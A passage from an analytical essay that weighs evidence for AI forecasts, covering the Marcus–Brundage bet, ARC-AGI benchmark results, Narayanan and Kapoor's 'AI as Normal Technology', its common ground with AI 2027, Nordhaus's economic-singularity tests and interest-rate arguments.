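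Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might manage: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

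In early December 2026 the bet is still open, with almost thirteen months left. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the last task is achievable, though the rules require success on all 20 papers. The proof is weaker evidence that AI can do the discovery task, because Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude and that task allows little or no human involvement.

Brundage loses the bet if there are more than two failures. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he needs all eight of the other tasks, including the discovery. Even if each had an independent 90% chance, he would get all eight only 43% of the time. One skill probably helps with another, so his real chance in that case would be higher, but the judges' taste in fiction could easily decide the bet.

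The bet between Marcus and Brundage is a poor test of whether language models are the wrong road. A reader pointed out that several of the tasks verge on superintelligence, so an AI could fail them and still be as capable as most people. A win for Brundage might not settle the question either, because if the winning system writes its own programs and uses a proof checker, Marcus could say that it is the combination of methods he had recommended. In February 2025 he wrote, in a commentary listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", and almost any addition to a model would mean that it no longer counted as pure scaling. Byrnes could less easily make such an argument, because he counted tools and extra training as part of a language model.

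### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns new skills, not by the skills they already have. In 2019 he published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, made of puzzles that are easy for people but were very hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

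GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The table gives the best scores for November 2026 in ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the foundation that Chollet co-founded.

| Version | What the solver does | Best AI score |
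|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out rules from coloured grids | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Solves harder puzzles of the same kind | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | 100% |

When the third version launched, every leading model scored below 1% on it. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By mid-October, less than seven months after the launch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

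Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* admits that this was wrong. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of rules, written in its own shorthand.

Its score depended heavily on how much it retained between moves. It scored 62.7% when it kept only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning. The higher figure seems the fairer comparison, because people also keep their thoughts between moves, though a sceptic might prefer the lower one, since poor memory is one of LeCun's complaints.

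The low scores at launch are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers choose tasks that current AI can't do. How long a test lasts is more informative. The first version lasted five years, and the third lasted about half a year.

### When a harder test is fair

ARC Prize had good reasons to replace its tests. When it launched the third version, it said that passing wouldn't prove general intelligence, and TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that it was already planning versions up to the fifth. The third version also measures something the second missed. Inkling 2 Small, a model made by Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but 2.6% on the third. The third version's games still have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, so ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI improving itself.

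However, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the test's creators took the scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. If failure was evidence of that gap, success has to be evidence against it, whatever test comes next. Someone might have given language models a 5% chance of passing in 2026 if they can't really adapt, and 40% if they can. Failure would then have been about 1.6 times as likely if the sceptics were right, while passing is 8 times as likely if they are wrong. ARC Prize largely accepts this evidence, since it calls Astra a step change, though not general intelligence.

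A person can therefore fairly replace a test that AI has passed if she can name a fault in it that would have mattered just as much had AI failed. She should first change her forecast by as much as the old result warrants, and then write down what a pass on the new test would make her believe. Barnett met the first two conditions, because incorrect programs could pass APPS regardless of who won the bet, and he moved his date by more than twenty years. Someone who announces only after each pass that the test never mattered is protecting a view from evidence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, makes this harder for himself by commenting publicly, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), on dated predictions he made in 2018. He dated some of them "not in my lifetime", by which he means after 2049.

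A missed date counts against people who predict fast progress, just as a language model passing a test counts against skeptics who predicted it would fail. A forecaster who moves her date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2030 has replaced a failed prediction with a later one. She may have a good reason, such as an unforeseen chip shortage, but the miss should still make her less confident in the theory behind the date, and she should say what she will conclude if the new prediction fails too. The AI 2027 team hasn't yet said this about its own dates.

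*2025 in AI predictions* (2026) lists several failed forecasts of fast progress. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. A model from another company solved the Riemann hypothesis eleven months after his deadline. McLau can fairly claim to have been nearly right about the pace, but his prediction still counts as a miss.

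## AI as Normal Technology and the evidence of the economy

A forecast of rapid change can also fail because people take a long time to make use of even a good technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, built a rival forecast on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to transform the economy. If they are right, benchmark scores and time horizons are poor guides to AI's effects, and economic statistics should be better.

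### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor define invention as the development of new AI methods, innovation as the building of products with them, and diffusion as the spread of those products through society. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product built on them. Early users then make simple apps with the editor, and people only later adapt their habits to what it can do.

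Each step has its own speed limit. AlphaZero trained against itself in only a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through experience, but this has taken more than two decades because crashes are dangerous and companies could expand their trials only slowly. Diffusion can take even longer. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed people.

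A product can also do well in tests and still perform poorly in use. Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from cases doctors already knew about.

Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly wary of figures on adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours in which people used it. If use rose to 40% of working hours and the gain per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 10% in total. Over five years, that would add about two percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling the normal rate, but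 over 25 years it would add only 0.4 points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation. The share of working hours is therefore a much better measure than the number of users.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance at both is already close to the best possible, because so many of the remaining failures are due to chance.

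Scott Alexander objected, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed to be good at forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that they compare AI with people who use tools, including AI, rather than with people's biological limits. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because better AI also improves the people it is compared with. They also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. Without an agreed margin, people would dispute whether AI that won narrowly had "meaningfully" outperformed humans.

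Narayanan was more specific in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra published in April 2025. She asked what would change his view that AI has to learn slowly, from real use.

| Possible observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing" |
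| By the end of 2026, a general assistant sends emails and books flights well enough that he would want to use it | Would significantly change his evaluation |
| Skills learned from games carry over well to open-ended tasks | Would count against the speed limit |
| AI companies let their own AIs lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money | Would substantially change his views |

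These are useful commitments, though nobody wrote resolution criteria for them, and Narayanan himself would have to judge whether an assistant was good enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic bears on the last row because it gave outsiders a partial view of how an AI company uses its own models. But METR mainly estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A doubled pace of research is some evidence against Narayanan's view, but he asked for evidence of how much authority staff had handed over to the models.

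In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They thought this was a mistake, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving, and they argue that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view either. However, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it improves its own successors.

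### Common ground with AI 2027

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future, but it failed to do so. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

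They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the world won't be normal at all if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful.

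Both sides thought AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the third version of ARC-AGI, which AI has since mastered. They also thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently. That prediction already looks doubtful after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician worked on the proof with Claude, so it isn't a strict counterexample, but more than two years remain before early 2029.

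AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology disagree mainly about what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of AI 2027 gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. They also think strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone, because AI would need to learn from the world outside. AI 2027 predicts that automating AI research will be enough to speed up progress dramatically. Neither side would trust present AI with critical systems, but only AI 2027 predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

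If both sides expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI, another year of gradual economic change is little evidence for either side over the other.

### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and restated the view of AI as normal technology. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform the world and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, ignore the bottlenecks, while others want to protect existing institutions from change. They put themselves in the quadrant that takes both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

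Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities, which is their central claim. The biggest change is that they pay more attention to AI that improves itself. Their first essay said a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a single moment of self-improvement, and their guide said they rarely discussed self-improvement because it wouldn't overcome outside bottlenecks. By November 2026, measuring progress towards it was first on their research agenda. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own trial of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

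In a 2026 note, Narayanan still predicts that AI could take over every well-defined task in most office jobs without a sudden break, because people would do the work that nobody can specify, which falls between those tasks. But he thinks that "full" self-improvement, with no human involvement, could disrupt people's control over AI, and he calls it a better target for regulation than superintelligence. This moves him closer to the concerns behind AI 2027, but not to its dates.

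The new essay also makes the forecast of slow change more dependent on policy. Kapoor and colleagues want bottlenecks studied and, where possible, removed. They ask how drug trials could become faster, and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If governments took this advice, AI would spread faster than the original essay implied, and anyone checking the forecast would have to work out whether it had been wrong or the reforms had worked.

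### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus had already looked in economic data for signs of an approaching takeoff. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) defined the singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year. He later published the study in a leading journal (Nordhaus 2021).

His argument depends on how easily information can replace everything else. He points out that consumers may love their iPhones but can't eat the electronic output. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly businesses switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity between labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, is above one, businesses spend a growing share of their money on the rapidly improving input, and growth speeds up. If it is below one, slow-growing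 labour holds the economy back, and better computers eventually make almost no difference.

In one simulation, the number of workers stays the same, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Nordhaus derived five signs of this process and added a sixth test in case official figures did not capture it.

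| Test | What an approaching singularity would show | Result with data up to 2014 or 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: about one |
| Productivity | Faster and faster growth | Negative: 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, well below the 1950s peak |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | Positive: up almost half a point a year since 2000 |
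| Capital compared with output | An accelerating rise | Negative: a slow fall overall |
| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Positive, but still small |
| Mismeasurement | Faster productivity growth in industries outside information technology | Negative |

Two of the six tests were therefore positive, but only weakly. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the trend in capital's share put that point around 2100, and the other positive test put it more than a century away. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, counts four of the six predictions as rejected, with estimates of the opposite sign. This slightly overstates the result, because Nordhaus found the substitution test ambiguous.

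More recent figures don't change the results much. US labour productivity grew by about 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers' share of income in businesses outside farming fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Capital's share was therefore about 46%. At the rate of increase Nordhaus used, it would reach 80% in the late 2090s, close to his original date.

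Investment has changed more. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates this investment's effect because the US imports much of the equipment. It also measures spending on building AI rather than what businesses gain from using it, so a boom in a normal technology could produce the same figure.

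A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on economic arguments like these, he would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. This seems a fair reading of the historical trends, but the tests are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which Nordhaus's model leaves out. In his simulation, capital improves at a constant 10% a year, and growth speeds up only because businesses use more of it. In AI 2027, the rate of improvement itself rises, and earlier trends can't show when that will begin.

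Nordhaus also gives a reason the data might change late. Productivity per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Automating the last human task therefore raises productivity far more than automating the earlier ones, and Narayanan expects people to keep this kind of task.

### What interest rates imply

Productivity figures describe the past, but interest rates depend partly on what people expect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within the next few decades. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and someone who expects everyone to be dead has hardly any. If many people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A standard formula in economics expresses the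 idea:

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here the real rate is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to move spending between years, and ρ is impatience, which includes the yearly chance of not being alive to spend the money. Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. The real rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 21% if growth is 20%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 10% chance of extinction every year, the rate is about 13%. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AI raises rates, so we can use the test without knowing which to expect.

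The three also found that real rates have tended to be higher in countries where forecasters expected faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so either markets were badly wrong or superintelligence was probably not close. Anyone sure that markets were wrong could try to profit by borrowing cheaply or betting against long-term bonds.

But the rate is much less sensitive to a chance of rapid change than to certainty about it. Let p be the chance that, by the time a bond pays out after T years, its owner is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth about 1 − p of its former value, so its yearly yield rises by:

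−ln(1 − p) / T

If p is 50%, this adds about 7 percentage points to a ten-year rate. If p is 10%, it adds only about 1 point to the ten-year rate and a third of a point to a 30-year rate. The argument is therefore strong evidence that investors don't share Kokotajlo's expectations, but it can't show that they have ruled out superintelligence.

Other forces can easily hide changes of that size. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in late 2025. If AI had caused the whole increase, the formula would imply a 26% chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. But government borrowing and central bank policy also affect rates, and companies borrow to build data centres whether or not they expect superintelligence. Workers who fear AI will take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.

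Markets can also be wrong. US share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when Covid was already spreading between countries, and then collapsed. Traders who saw the pandemic coming could spend their profits a month later, but someone who bets on superintelligence may get paid only after money has lost most of its value to her, or after everyone has died. Even investors who believe in a fast takeoff therefore have limited reason to make the trades that would correct the price.

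Share prices aren't decisive evidence either. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. Investors could pay that much because they expect either an intelligence explosion or a very profitable software company.

### A boom would reveal more than its absence

Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Economic statistics directly test only the last of these claims. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worried that AI companies would use their systems almost entirely for further research, doing just enough business with customers to keep investors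 happy. Outsiders would then see little until the companies used a far more capable AI for other work.

Suppose a forecaster compares the hypothesis that an AI takeoff begins in 2027 with the hypothesis that AI is a normal technology. She gives a 15% chance that US productivity will grow by 6% or more that year if the takeoff begins, since most of its effects may stay inside a few companies, and a 0.5% chance if AI is a normal technology. Growth that fast would favour the takeoff by a factor of 30, while slower growth would favour normal technology by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.995 / 0.85). Economic data is a stronger test of Paul Christiano's version of a gradual takeoff, because he expects world output to double over four years before it doubles in one.

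Economic evidence can still count against the fast scenarios, because an AI company needs chips, electricity and money even if it keeps its best models to itself. AI 2027's forecast of the leading company's 2025 revenue was close, and a collapse in revenue would have counted against the scenario. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect a successful product's revenue to grow.

More informative evidence would have to come from inside the companies, where outsiders can see least, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and both groups want companies to disclose more.

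### Can any delay count as diffusion?

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to refute, since someone could hold it through many years of remarkable progress in AI without having to change it. If AI passes harder and harder tests and nothing happens in the economy, they can keep saying that diffusion takes time. They call their thesis "almost tautological", give no probabilities, and decline to forecast what comes after the world they describe.

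*AI is not normal technology* makes a related criticism. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The discussion of *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the question of whether the name still fits if AI eventually becomes general. Narayanan told Cotra that people were "definitely headed for" a world in which company bosses must defer to AI to stay competitive. If such a world counts as normal as long as it takes decades to arrive, the claim that AI is normal technology is mostly about speed.

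Claims about the speed of change can be tested, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made riskier ones than their opponents. Economic growth of 20% a year in the 2030s, or strong AGI in wide use by 2035, would refute them, and they could not explain either away by appealing to slow diffusion. An ordinary economy in 2030 would be much easier to reconcile with AI 2027. That forecast is easier to test against evidence about AI research itself.

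Diffusion would explain more if Narayanan and Kapoor identified the barriers to AI adoption before a delay occurred. They think that regulation, the risk of serious mistakes and unwritten knowledge slow AI down, so it should spread fastest where these barriers are weakest. Software is a good test because programmers can check code easily and face little regulation. Narayanan says in his 2026 note that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but output has risen only moderately and the companies still need engineers.

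That result fits Narayanan's view well, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also expect people to move to the remaining tasks until AI can do all of them. Narayanan would have more trouble explaining the outcome if AI took over those tasks too and companies kept few engineers. If companies still needed engineers after years of AI that could do every part of the job in tests, that would be much stronger evidence that the tests missed something.
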